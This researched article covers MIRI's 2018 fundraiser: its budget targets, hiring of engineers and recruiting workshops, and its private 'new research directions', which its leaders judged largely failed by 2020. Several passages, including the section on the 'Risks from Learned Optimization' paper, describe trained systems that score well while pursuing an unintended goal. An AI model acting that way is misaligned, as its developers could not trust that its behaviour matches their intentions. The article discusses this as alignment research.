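# MIRI's 2018 Fundraiser: Its Budget, Hiring Goal and Research Claims, and What Came of Them

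## What MIRI announced in November 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that for most of its history has worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. On 22 November 2018 it published *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which described a mostly private line of research it had begun the year before. Four days later it opened a fundraiser to pay for a larger team, because it believed more engineers would speed up this research. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research had "largely failed".

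### MIRI and Agent Foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It aimed at first to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own account in *About MIRI*, Yudkowsky realised within a few years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013.

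In 2018 MIRI counted three other teams dedicated to technical alignment work, at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan from November 2018, states the problem in its central question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" MIRI was particularly concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about as wide a range of things as people can. It thought AGI was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, especially if developers built it with brute-force methods whose results they could not interpret.

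MIRI's first research agenda was mathematical. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reasoned that since nobody knew much about the design of a superintelligent system, researchers should start with the basic concepts and theory that its builders would need. MIRI later described the agenda as several approaches to a single problem, which it called embedded agency. A chess program is separate from its game and never has to model itself, but an AI system acting in the real world is part of the world it has to understand. It is smaller than that world, it has to reason about itself as one of the things in it, and its own parts may work against each other.

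One result of this work, logical induction, shows how a reasoner could in principle assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Soares valued it because MIRI's researchers had been unable to write down any such theory a few years earlier. It had no engineering use, and he did not claim that it had one.

### The second line of research

MIRI had tried to broaden its research before. In *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* (2016), it announced a second agenda, on systems that learn, and expected to spend about half of its time on it. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the researchers on that agenda left on good terms for other projects in 2017, and MIRI cut the work back because it found the problems "less obviously tractable" than its others.

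The next attempt began in the spring of 2017. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that MIRI's senior staff now expected AGI somewhat sooner than before. One reason was that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used fairly general algorithms and had improved within months from being no match for the weakest professionals to dominating the best. The shift was moderate, and MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, but it was enough to change the plan. MIRI would spend the year on directions it called "very preliminary and exploratory", keep that work out of public view at least until late 2017, and look for software engineers who could quickly build and test ideas.

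By December 2017, MIRI planned to add around ten research staff in two years, most of them engineers. *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2017) introduced the first two engineers: Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, formerly lead architect at the search startup Quixey. In a footnote, MIRI cautioned donors that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work".

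### What the new research was

The November 2018 update is still the main public account of what these people were hired to do. It carries Soares's byline, but several staff members wrote it, and he said in the first footnote that he endorsed all of it and had written "a decent number of the words". The research grew out of separate ideas of Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, and Fallenstein had started work on a precursor about three years earlier.

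MIRI described the work under three themes. The most ambitious was a search for new low-level foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent.

Gradient descent is the procedure behind most modern machine learning. A neural network is in effect a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The developer picks a loss function L, which measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. The computer then works out, for every parameter at once, which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little in that direction:

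θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all the parameters, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. After enough steps the network does well on the examples, but nobody has decided how it does so, and the finished parameters are very hard to interpret.

MIRI's other complaint, besides opacity, was that a system can score well on L while internally pursuing something else. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected for genes that spread but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. MIRI wanted a replacement as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but transparent and alignable by design. It did not expect its algorithms to match existing methods on speed or efficiency, or to sort cat pictures any time soon. It granted that many ways of attempting this are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but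 thought its own had a chance.

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) shared the update on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter, Charlie Steiner, wondered what an alternative would look like. Steiner pointed out that any model that can recognise a cat will be complicated, but suggested that one could perhaps be built from reusable pieces about the size of a human thought. Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected that MIRI used "optimization" for two different things: finding the highest or lowest point of a function, and an agent's reshaping of its surroundings to suit its preferences.

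Maxwell had a point about the word "optimization." The evolution example needs both senses, because the fear is that a search in the first sense will produce an agent in the second, but the double meaning leaves the theme vague. "Foundations for optimization" could mean a new way of training systems or a new design for agents, and MIRI did not say which. Soares's later description, in MIRI's 2020 update, of "new pragmatically-feasible foundations for alignable AI" also fits either reading.

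Another theme was finding parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition". MIRI added that it did not mean GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write symbols and rules by hand. Such programs are easy to read but learn little. MIRI also did not want to cut itself off from subsymbolic systems such as neural networks, which learn a great deal but spread what they have learned over numbers that mean nothing individually. It apparently wanted something in between. Its 2017 fundraiser post gives some idea of the standard. The post said that developers of an AGI should know which cognitive problem each part of the system is working on and how the parts interact.

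In the remaining theme, MIRI was experimenting with alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had so far put into computational environments, meaning simulations where they can run a system and watch how it fails. MIRI did not name the problems. Elsewhere in the update, it gave examples of questions the work might shed light on, including whether one can set a loophole-free upper limit on the amount of optimization inside an optimizer.

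MIRI said a little more about its methods. Its researchers built software to test their intuitions, along with infrastructure that let them repeat this process quickly. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language that treats a program as a set of mathematical functions, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. A type records what sort of thing an expression is, such as a number or a list, and the computer rejects a program whose types do not fit together. In its next fundraiser post, MIRI (2019) mentioned experience with richer type systems, in which types can depend on values, as useful for applicants. In such a system, a programmer can state, for instance, that a function returns a list exactly as long as the one it received, and have the computer check it. The attraction for alignment research is fairly clear, since a researcher can state an abstract property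 of a system and get a definite answer about whether the code has it.

MIRI kept the technical substance private. Under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them.

### Deconfusion

MIRI called the common purpose of its old and new research "deconfusion". Soares defined this as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give eight equals zero. Soares wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. At twenty he no longer was, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out after 1700, not because he had become a better mathematician than those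 of 1700.

Cantor counted two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If you put eight new objects in front of the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on, you can still number everything, because the new objects take the first eight places and each old one moves up by eight. So eight plus infinity is infinity, without any paradox. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no definite answer, so the step that led to eight equals zero is not allowed. A student can learn this in an afternoon, which was the part of the story MIRI cared about most, since it hoped to give future AGI developers concepts they could use without having to rediscover them.

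Soares thought that people were still as confused about alignment as mathematicians in 1700 were about infinity. He observed that nobody need fear AlphaGo taking over, even on an implausibly large computer, partly because it reasons about a Go board and not about the world. Some alignment difficulties seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer with muddled ideas about a forest full of spirits surely does this and a chess program does not, but Soares could not say precisely what the difference is, and he suspected that even his questions about it were confused.

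MIRI's choices are hard to understand without this idea. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, said in the update that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" if she lacked the concept. MIRI came closest to giving an example of the private work in its 2019 post, where Soares wrote that progress might mean noticing that order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "less than" or "contained in", was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He conceded that this was extremely abstract.

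### Why MIRI wanted engineers

Agent Foundations had been hard to staff. MIRI knew how to speed it up only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and new researchers had to match MIRI's own taste in problems very closely. The new work, by contrast, seemed to "give out its own guideposts". MIRI did not explain the phrase, but it probably means that each step suggested the next, so newcomers needed less instinct for where to look. Work in code also gives quick and definite results. MIRI told recruits they would be able to see whether a program passed its type check or a proof had gone through.

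MIRI therefore widened its search. Applicants needed the ability of a very good Google programmer and had to be "fairly close on research taste", but they did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. On 28 November, MIRI (2018) announced in *MIRI's Newest Recruit* that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, and said that its new research areas could "absorb a large number of programmers and computer scientists". Kmett himself, however, would help with recruitment and work on his own programming language, which MIRI did not count among the new directions.

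This argument linked the research to the fundraiser. An organisation that can use only a few unusual mathematicians soon runs out of good ways to spend a large donation, and MIRI had earlier planned to stop growing at 13 to 17 research staff. It dropped that ceiling in 2017, when it judged that the amount of extra money it could use rose roughly in line with the number of researchers and engineers it could add. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) repeats the argument that the new directions "benefit a lot more from a larger team" and need skills that are much easier to hire for.

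The reasoning seems sound for programming but weaker for deconfusion. A type checker can show that a program is consistent, but not that its abstractions are the right ones for thinking about alignment. MIRI itself said that, for the moment, people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. So more engineers could well mean more experiments, but a handful of senior people would still have to decide what the experiments had clarified. If that was the bottleneck, which donors had no way to check, hiring would have helped less than MIRI hoped.

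Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, opened the appeal on 26 November with *MIRI's 2018 Fundraiser* (2018). He asked for $500,000 so that the year's donations would match MIRI's expected spending in 2019, and set a second target of $1.2 million in case the organisation grew faster. Nearly all the uncertainty in his spending forecast came from how many research staff MIRI would hire.

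## The budget, the fundraising targets and the hiring goal

### How MIRI calculated its targets

Bourgon derived both targets from the rule of thumb "make enough each year to pay for the next year". MIRI thought this suited a fast-growing nonprofit with healthy reserves and a budget spent mostly on researchers' salaries. Under the rule, it would have the money for each year's salaries before the year began.

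The calculation needed an estimate of next year's spending and a figure for this year's income. For spending, Bourgon estimated a range for each major category and combined them into a forecast for 2019 of $4.4 million to $5.5 million, with a point estimate of $4.8 million. That was a steep rise from $2.1 million in 2017 and an expected $3.5 million in 2018. As for income, MIRI had raised about $4.3 million between 1 January and 25 November 2018, leaving aside money that donors had earmarked for AI Impacts, an independent research group housed at MIRI. In millions of dollars, the targets were the differences:

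4.8 − 4.3 = 0.5 (the "mainline" target)

5.5 − 4.3 = 1.2 (the "accelerated growth" target)

The bottom of the range gives a target of $100,000 ($4.4 million − $4.3 million). Bourgon mentioned this in a footnote as a possible "Target 0.5", but worried that so small a goal would mislead donors about a $4.4 million budget.

The forecast covered only business-as-usual spending and left out one-time costs, above all the cost of moving to larger offices, which Bourgon expected to be very large at some point in the next couple of years. He also pointed out that his model treated the spending categories as independent and ignored the likelihood that MIRI would spend more if it raised more. Both simplifications probably made the range too narrow. If costs vary independently, a high figure in one category tends to offset a low one in another, but a good year for hiring raises salaries, office costs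 and visa fees together.

MIRI had about 1.5 years of reserves at the forecast rate of spending, or roughly $7.2 million. The rule has a consequence for reserves that is easy to miss. Write R for reserves at the end of a year, I for income and S for spending. Then

R(this year) − R(last year) = I(this year) − S(this year)

and if this year's income equals next year's spending, the right-hand side becomes S(next year) − S(this year). Reserves therefore grow by the same number of dollars as the annual budget. MIRI's cushion beyond the coming year's budget, about $2.4 million, would stay fixed while the budget grew, so its reserves would cover a little less time each year. With a budget of $6.8 million they would cover about 1.35 years. This is a reasonable position for a growing organisation, provided that its forecasts are about right.

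### What the fundraiser raised

The fundraiser closed on 31 December 2018 with $946,981 from 345 donors. MIRI met its $500,000 target and got about 79% of the way to $1.2 million. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (February 2019) gives a slightly later count of $951,817 from 348 donors.

About 37% of this was matching money, which sponsors add to what donors give. The largest share came from the Double Up Drive, a challenge run by the poker player Dan Smith and other professional players, whose sponsors matched $229,000 of donations to MIRI. Donors' employers added over $62,000. Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million to match donations to nonprofits on Giving Tuesday, 27 November, and the money ran out within 16 seconds. By then 11 MIRI donors had made 20 donations, worth $40,072.

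The smallest campaign, WeTrust Spring, took donations in the cryptocurrency ether. It matched them using Liberal Radicalism, a formula that Glen Weyl, Zoë Hitzig and Vitalik Buterin devised to reward charities with many donors. In its basic form, a charity's funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred donations of 1 count as 10,000 and a single donation of 100 counts as only 100. The organisers then scale the results down to fit the matching pool. MIRI drew 64 qualifying donations, against 22 for the runner-up, and took over 91% of the matching funds, but the campaign brought it only a little over $31,000.

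Without any matching, donors had given roughly $600,000 of their own money, still enough to meet the $500,000 target.

MIRI reported income of just over $5.1 million for 2018, 12% less than in 2017. The $4.3 million raised by 25 November and the fundraiser together come to slightly more, about $5.25 million, and MIRI did not explain the difference. By either total, the fundraiser supplied less than a fifth of the year's income. More than half came from three sources. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave $1.4 million, an anonymous Ethereum investor in Canada gave $1.02 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on the long-term future, recommended grants of $529,000.

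Donors funded MIRI as a whole, apart from a few restricted grants such as $150,000 from Open Philanthropy for people retraining in alignment. One budget covered the new research directions, Agent Foundations and the operations staff, so nobody can trace a donation to the 2018 fundraiser to a particular project.

### What MIRI spent

MIRI spent more than its point estimate in each year from 2018 to 2020. The table compares MIRI's forecasts with the spending it reported and with the expenses in its tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica collects under the title *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

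| Year | Point estimate | Range | Spending MIRI reported | Overrun on point estimate | Expenses in tax filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8M (December 2017) | none given | about $3.75M | 34% | $3.66M |
| 2019 | $4.8M (November 2018) | $4.4M–$5.5M | about $6M | 25% | $6.05M |
| 2020 | $6.8M (December 2019) | $6.4M–$7.4M | slightly above $7.4M | about 9% | $7.72M |

MIRI exceeded its 2018 spending forecast largely by choice. Its December 2017 fundraiser had brought in about $2.5 million, twice the highest target set in MIRI (2017). The biggest use of the extra money was recruitment, including about $170,000 for nine research interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average. MIRI also spent about $300,000 on an office in Berkeley. The landlord wanted a tenant from 1 November but MIRI could not move until January, and the open-plan space needed renovation. MIRI used some of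 the money to give raises to staff who had been earning well below market rates. Without the office, 2018 spending would still have been over 20% above the forecast.

The 2019 figures may not be directly comparable, because the forecast left out one-time costs and the $6 million may include some, such as the cost of MIRI's move that January. Renovation is probably not the main reason spending exceeded the forecast, since tax filings spread renovation costs over several years and the filing for 2019 shows about the same total. MIRI (2019) acknowledged that spending had exceeded the whole forecast range, and noted that it matched the higher end of estimates revised internally early in the year.

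Most of the growth in spending since 2017 came from doubling the staff. But MIRI had planned to grow, and it hired slightly fewer researchers and engineers than it had hoped, so headcount alone does not explain why the forecast was too low. Higher pay may be part of the reason. MIRI said in 2018 that it was now more willing to pay competitive salaries for senior technical people, and according to ProPublica, Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer hired that year, earned $428,513 in 2019, about 7% of all expenses. Salaries and wages across the organisation rose by about $1.27 million between 2018 and 2019, while total expenses rose by $2.39 million, so nearly half of the increase came from other costs.

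MIRI (2020) attributed most of the 2020 overrun to the pandemic, during which it moved staff to more rural areas and paid for precautions. It forecast spending of $6 million to $7.5 million for 2021. Actual expenses were within that range, at $6.81 million according to the tax filing.

Judged by the funding rule, MIRI's 2018 income of just over $5.1 million was enough to cover the $4.8 million it expected to spend in 2019, but about $0.9 million less than it actually spent. (The tax filing puts 2018 revenue at $5.71 million including investment income, which cuts the gap to about $0.3 million.) Meeting the $1.2 million target in full would not have closed the gap, because that target assumed spending of at most $5.5 million. The shortfall was much larger a year later, when ProPublica lists revenue of $4.76 million for 2019 against expenses of $7.72 million for 2020. MIRI had reserves for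 this purpose and was in no danger, but donors who took the 2018 targets as the cost of the coming year's work would have underestimated it.

### The hiring goal

MIRI aimed to add about ten research staff by the end of 2019. When the 2018 fundraiser opened, it had added two, Ben Weinstein-Raun and James Payor, and Bourgon still called ten "a doable (though ambitious) goal". Kmett became the third two days later.

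In May 2019 Bourgon lowered the forecast to six to eight hires by the end of the year, though he thought nine or ten remained quite possible. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight people and expected a ninth, Seraphina Nix, to join in February. She would bring the research team to 20, counting one person on a six-month trial.

MIRI came close to its goal, but the count of eight overstates how many people it added to the new research directions. Kmett's main project was his own programming language, although he moved to Berkeley in 2019 and helped with MIRI's engineering work. Evan Hubinger, another of the eight, planned to continue public research on how to stop trained systems from pursuing goals other than the ones they were trained for. MIRI did not publish how the rest divided their time.

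Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI researcher who had helped with recruiting since late 2017, said hiring had differed from his prediction partly because he had come to think MIRI needed to be pickier about its engineers' technical ability than he had first believed. This weakens MIRI's argument that engineers would be easier to hire, since a higher bar leaves fewer candidates.

### The recruiting workshops

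MIRI found most of its candidates through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop series it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The workshops lasted four to five days, and the organisers paid all expenses. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* lists the venue as CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Participants spent about half the time on reasoning techniques and half on the alignment problem. MIRI admitted only people whom Shlegeris judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar", but it also wanted to get capable computer scientists thinking about AI risk wherever they ended up working.

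The first workshop took place in February 2018, and seven more followed that year. By the time of its 2018 review, MIRI had hired one participant full-time and taken on four as interns, and it thought about ten others had a good chance of joining within a year. MIRI ran another eight workshops in 2019. In December 2019, CFAR (2019) reported that MIRI had hired six graduates of the programme in total. So at most five of those ten or so people had joined, and MIRI had made roughly one hire for every three workshops.

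Six hires is a large number for a research team of 20, and other organisations benefited as well. CFAR counted 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, including at OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and judged that the workshops had played a real part in nine of these. Three of the 12 had already left those positions. CFAR was asking for donations in the same post, so it had a reason to estimate generously, but it acknowledged that neither its staff nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops. The programme also took about a third of CFAR's staff time, on top of what MIRI spent.

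MIRI planned ten workshops for 2020 and expected to add around ten research staff by the end of 2021, but the expansion stopped well before then. In December 2020, when its leaders had lost most of their hope in the new research, MIRI announced that some of the staff who had worked on it were leaving because the organisation was moving away from the work that suited them best. It did not say how many were leaving. MIRI (2025) recalled that its team was largest in 2020 and that it had scaled back by 2022. By 2023 MIRI had no further workshops planned.

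### The money after 2019

MIRI's next fundraiser, in December 2019, had a single target of $1 million, which MIRI said would leave it with 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves. Bourgon no longer tied the target to raising a full year's budget in advance. Under that rule, MIRI would have had to raise $6.8 million over the year.

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 from at least 259 donors. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists possible reasons for the shortfall without ranking them, including low cryptocurrency prices, changes to US tax law, and donors' difficulty in judging private research. MIRI also thought chance had played a part, since between one and four large donors strongly affected the total each year, and this time nobody gave more than $100,000. Another possible reason is that MIRI took part in only one outside matching campaign, compared with three in 2018. This probably explains much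 of the fall from 2018, when the total without matching money was also about $600,000, but it cannot explain the much larger drop from $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI entered 2020 with reserves of 1.2 to 1.4 years, close to what it had wanted.

Large funders more than made up the difference. In 2020, MIRI had by December received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another funder of work on existential risk), and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy provided more than two thirds of the total. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, because it already had strong support and preferred to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

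MIRI went five years without a fundraiser. MIRI (2024) cited the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced ambitions in alignment research as reasons. ProPublica lists revenue of $25.6 million for 2021, more than three times that of any earlier year. MIRI relied partly on this money from 2022 to 2024, when its revenue fell below $2 million a year.

When MIRI returned to donors in December 2025, it mainly asked them to fund public communication and policy work on the dangers of superintelligence. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and now wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, so it sought another $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it, bringing the total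 to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

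## What MIRI said about its research progress, 2018 to 2020

MIRI published four assessments of the new research directions in just over two years. All of them came from its own leaders, and outsiders could not check them against the research because it was private.

| Date | Progress so far | What MIRI expected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | New and "exciting-feeling" lines of inquiry had opened | Nobody expected the work "to die soon"; some hoped it would eventually open routes to every basic alignment problem |
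| May 2019 | "Steady and significant", but significantly slower than MIRI would like | No forecast of results |
| December 2019 | Steady, but slower than expected | Exciting results "reasonably soon" |
| December 2020 | "Limited"; the project had "largely failed" | A search for more promising plans |

### The forecasts of 2018 and 2019

The boldest hope in November 2018 came from some of MIRI's staff, who said the work "may eventually" solve the basic alignment problems. MIRI explained in a footnote that these were the problems developers must solve to have an AGI carry out limited tasks, not everything needed to align a fully autonomous system pursuing humanity's long-term interests.

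MIRI was just as open about the weaknesses in its update. It called the work "blue sky" research, guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it, and said that progress was visible mostly through abstract arguments. It promised neither a product nor a date. In the same post, MIRI called it "very possible" that it would clear up enough confusion in time to help the developers of AGI. These statements are compatible, since a long shot can be worth funding if the payoff is large enough, but they included very few claims that could later be proved wrong.

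MIRI said its staff had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but it did not list any. A list would have let donors check later whether MIRI had achieved them, even if the technical details stayed private.

The forecast that the work would not die out soon was at least definite enough to check. Most readers would probably judge it wrong, because the work was the main effort of MIRI's research leaders for only about two years, though some staff continued it after that.

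In May 2019, Bourgon wrote in MIRI's review of 2018 that progress was in line with the organisation's "high expectations", and attributed the slow pace partly to the usual difficulties of software development. By December, Soares described the year's progress as slower than expected, but for a different reason. In MIRI (2019), he said he was disappointed by how much time had gone into "deconfusing myself and shoring up my frameworks", and that he had expected more exciting results sooner.

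Soares's explanation weakens MIRI's case to donors, because new engineers could speed up the software but probably not his own thinking. MIRI nevertheless said in December 2019 that it remained optimistic that it could turn more staff hours into faster progress, while it was still looking for its research bottlenecks.

Soares's forecast of exciting results "reasonably soon" was the most testable claim MIRI made about the new directions in these years, although he gave no date and only MIRI could say whether a private result was exciting. Judging by MIRI's own reports, the forecast failed. A year later MIRI reported no such result, and it wrote in its newsletter that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" that year.

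### What counted as progress

Soares's one example of progress, finding that order theory fitted three apparently unrelated problems, makes more sense with a little of the mathematics. A partial order is any relation ≤ that obeys three rules:

a ≤ a

if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a = b

if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c

The rules hold for ordinary numbers when ≤ has its usual meaning, for sets when it means "is contained in", and for positive whole numbers when it means "divides". A theorem that follows from the rules alone therefore holds in all three cases.

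One well-known example, the Knaster–Tarski theorem, concerns orders in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. If a function f on such an order preserves it, so that a ≤ b always gives f(a) ≤ f(b), then f(x) = x for some x. A researcher with three separate puzzles about self-referential systems might find that each reduces to showing that such an x exists, and settle all three with one argument. This is only an illustration, because MIRI did not say which three problems Soares had in mind or which part of order theory he used.

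Soares said he felt less confused every week. He described the daily experience as staring at an obstacle for hours and then realising that he and his colleagues had been thinking about it wrongly. This feeling is weak evidence of progress, even for the person who has it, because a neat redescription of a problem can be as satisfying as a real insight. Soares seems to have recognised this. He treated the gains in clarity as a basis for producing results on the central obstacles in alignment, and he was still waiting for those results.

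Staff accounts add little about the content of the research. In a November 2019 question-and-answer session, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his private technical work as thinking about "various kinds of math" and implementing things related to it. He warned that there were many questions he could not answer. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* covers a later project, which Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. It is unclear whether any former staff member has published a fuller account of the work that began in 2017.

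More is known about Edward Kmett's role, partly because his main project was separate from the new directions. MIRI (2018) introduced him as the developer who had popularised lenses in functional programming. A lens pairs a way to read one part of a data structure with a way to replace that part. Programmers can chain lenses, so a lens from a company to its address and a lens from an address to its postcode combine into a lens from the company to the postcode.

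MIRI hired Kmett to work on programming languages that are highly reliable and highly efficient. Soares considered this very ambitious, but thought the world would be better off with fast languages that also let programmers get strong formal guarantees about their code. MIRI said that Kmett's help with its engineering projects gave its work "some amount of practical grounding".

### The verdict of December 2020

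Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as the focus of their main efforts. They based this judgment on their private estimate of the odds. MIRI did not report a decisive experiment or a proof that the approach could not work.

Soares, who had access to the technical work, could not say whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the inherent difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the underlying theory. The answer affects what researchers should try next. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another team could do better with it. If the domain was simply very hard, the same idea might work with many more years of effort. If the theory was flawed, that would be a reason to drop the approach altogether. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the technical work.

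Soares said that he and Yudkowsky also lost hope partly because they sensed they were moving too slowly to finish in time, a reason independent of the other three. Alignment research has to be ready before somebody builds AGI. Suppose a line of research is sound and making steady progress but needs another 30 years, and AGI is 15 years away. Its leaders would do better to look for something faster, even something with fairly poor odds.

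The argument is valid, but it relies on being able to judge how long the research would take. Soares had given a reason to doubt this a year earlier, in December 2019, when he wrote that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and that surprisingly rapid progress sometimes follows. If so, three slow years are not very strong evidence that the next three will be slow. He may have had better evidence from inside the project, or he may have come to expect AGI sooner. It is unclear from MIRI's update which was the case.

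The pandemic may have hastened the decision to move away from the 2017 research. Many researchers spent 2020 living and working together in quieter rural places, and MIRI said that this shortened feedback cycles and led to more experiments aimed at the questions its plans depended on. It described the move away from the 2017 research as the biggest change of direction to come out of this. So MIRI saw the decision partly as a sign that its researchers were working better.

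Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind the work, and thought it might be possible to rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in how they had gone about them. Some staff stayed on to try, while others moved to different experiments or left. MIRI noted that a rescue attempt would take time away from looking for a better plan. In a 2025 comment on MIRI's fundraiser post, one employee still called what was apparently the same effort the right bet, but said it had resulted in essentially nothing.

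MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, and did not conclude that other researchers had been right. They expected that whatever they tried next would look little like the work that was popular outside MIRI. They might support several unrelated approaches, commit to a new one, or use ideas from the 2017 research in future plans.

### The public research

Agent Foundations research continued alongside the private work. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gave predictions of its progress by Scott Garrabrant, who led this research, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest, 3 modest, 4 modest-to-strong and 5 sizeable. One important result counted for more than many small ones. MIRI published his scores for the year in May 2019.

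| Category | What it covers | Predicted | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How an agent should work out the consequences of its possible choices | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How an agent can model a world that is larger than itself and contains it | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How to build a capable agent that can be trusted with a task | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How to keep a system's parts from working towards unintended goals | 2 | 2 |
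| Other | Work that fits none of these or cuts across them | 2 | 2 |

Progress fell short of the prediction in three categories and exceeded it in none. The scores for decision theory, embedded world-models and robust delegation were also lower than in 2017, when they were 3, 2 and 4.

MIRI warned against reading these scores as a measure of its overall progress. The scores covered only published work, and more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected when he made the predictions. The low scores therefore combine the effects of less progress and less publication, which outsiders can't separate. Timing also affected the scores. Garrabrant rated one result on embedded world-models a 2 but counted it towards 2017, when Sam Eisenstat produced it, rather than 2018, when it was written up.

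The forecasts had limits even before this. Garrabrant graded his own predictions, and regrouping the categories made MIRI's earlier record look better than it was. In 2016, for example, MIRI predicted a score of 1 for research on how an agent can trust a smarter successor, and gave it a 4. It predicted a 3 for making systems tolerate errors, and gave that a 1. MIRI later put both under robust delegation, where, as it pointed out, the misses partly cancelled out. Still, MIRI had written these forecasts down and scored them, which it never did for the new directions. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

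In 2018 MIRI had also mentioned two forthcoming papers. One, with the working title "The Inner Alignment Problem", came out in 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Evan Hubinger, who had begun as an intern, wrote it with Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI. The paper deals with the danger that MIRI had illustrated with evolution. Training may produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, but not the intended one. Suppose developers train a program to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green sign. The program may learn to look for green signs instead. It would score perfectly in training, and the mistake would show only in a maze where the sign was somewhere else.

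Garrabrant thought the paper was about as important an account of the central difficulties as "Embedded Agency", MIRI's main explanation of its older research. MIRI was also very pleased with the discussion and research the paper prompted elsewhere. It was probably MIRI's most successful public output of the period, but the search for an alternative to gradient descent did not obviously contribute to it.

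The other paper was to present Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. This problem concerns an agent that wants to build a successor, or modify itself, without losing its goals. Suppose the agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and wants to build a successor that does the same. To approve the successor in general, it has to show that whatever the successor proves is true:

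if T proves φ, then φ

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only for those φ that it can already prove. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that all of its own proofs are sound. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor's own successor must use a still weaker one, so reasoning power declines with each generation. A design "tiles" if an agent can approve a copy of itself, that copy can approve another, and so on.

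Soares said he had found his solution while working mainly on the new directions, and gave it as an example of useful connections between strands of MIRI's research. The paper would thus have given outsiders a rare chance to examine a result from that period of private work. In November 2018 he said it would be out "soon", then corrected this to "eventually", because he was not spending much time writing papers. MIRI still described it as forthcoming in May 2019. MIRI's lists of write-ups in December 2019 and December 2020 do not include it, so it had probably not appeared by then. Eisenstat did publish a tiling result in 2018, for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, but MIRI took care to distinguish it from Soares's.

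In 2020 MIRI singled out two pieces of public work as the most interesting. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are an alternative to the usual picture of an agent, in which a fixed boundary separates it from its environment and information passes through fixed channels. A frame consists of a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of ways the environment might be, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair:

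A × E → W

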